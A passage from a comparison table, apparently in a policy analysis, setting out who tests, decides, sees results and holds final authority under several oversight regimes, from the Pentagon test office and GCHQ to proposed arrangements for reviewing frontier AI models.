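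| Pentagon test office | The test office and the armed services | Senior Pentagon officials, after the director's report | The defence secretary and Congress; the public sees less | The defence secretary |
| British cyber security centre | GCHQ | GCHQ's panels, with the centre's chief above them | GCHQ and an independent judge | GCHQ's director, then the foreign secretary |
| Navy reactor programme | The Navy and the Energy Department | The programme's director | The programme, and auditors at times | The secretaries of the two departments |
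| Executive Order 14409 today | Several agencies, reportedly | The NSA's director | Cleared officials; developers "as appropriate" | The defence secretary and the president |
| Liu's plan for the order | Government-funded research centres | The NSA's director | The centre, its sponsor and the NSA | The defence secretary and the president |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed firms that developers hire | The commerce secretary, in an emergency | The verifier, the developer and Commerce; the public sees a redacted report | A federal court, for final orders |
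| Barrier, joint decision and summary | The NSA and a civilian body | Either can designate; both must agree to withhold | Both bodies and an auditor; the public sees a summary | The president |
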